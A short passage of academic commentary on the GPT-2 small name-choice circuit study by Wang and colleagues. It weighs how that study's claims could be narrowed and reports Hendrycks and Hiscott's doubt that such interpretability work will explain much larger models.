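Wang and colleagues could answer criticism of their wording by claiming only that, given a particular baseline, 26 heads largely preserve GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. A critic of the design might ask them to compare these heads with others from the same layers that matter as much to the model in general. Neither change would satisfy Hendrycks and Hiscott, who could accept the whole account of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names and still doubt that this kind of research will explain much larger models.
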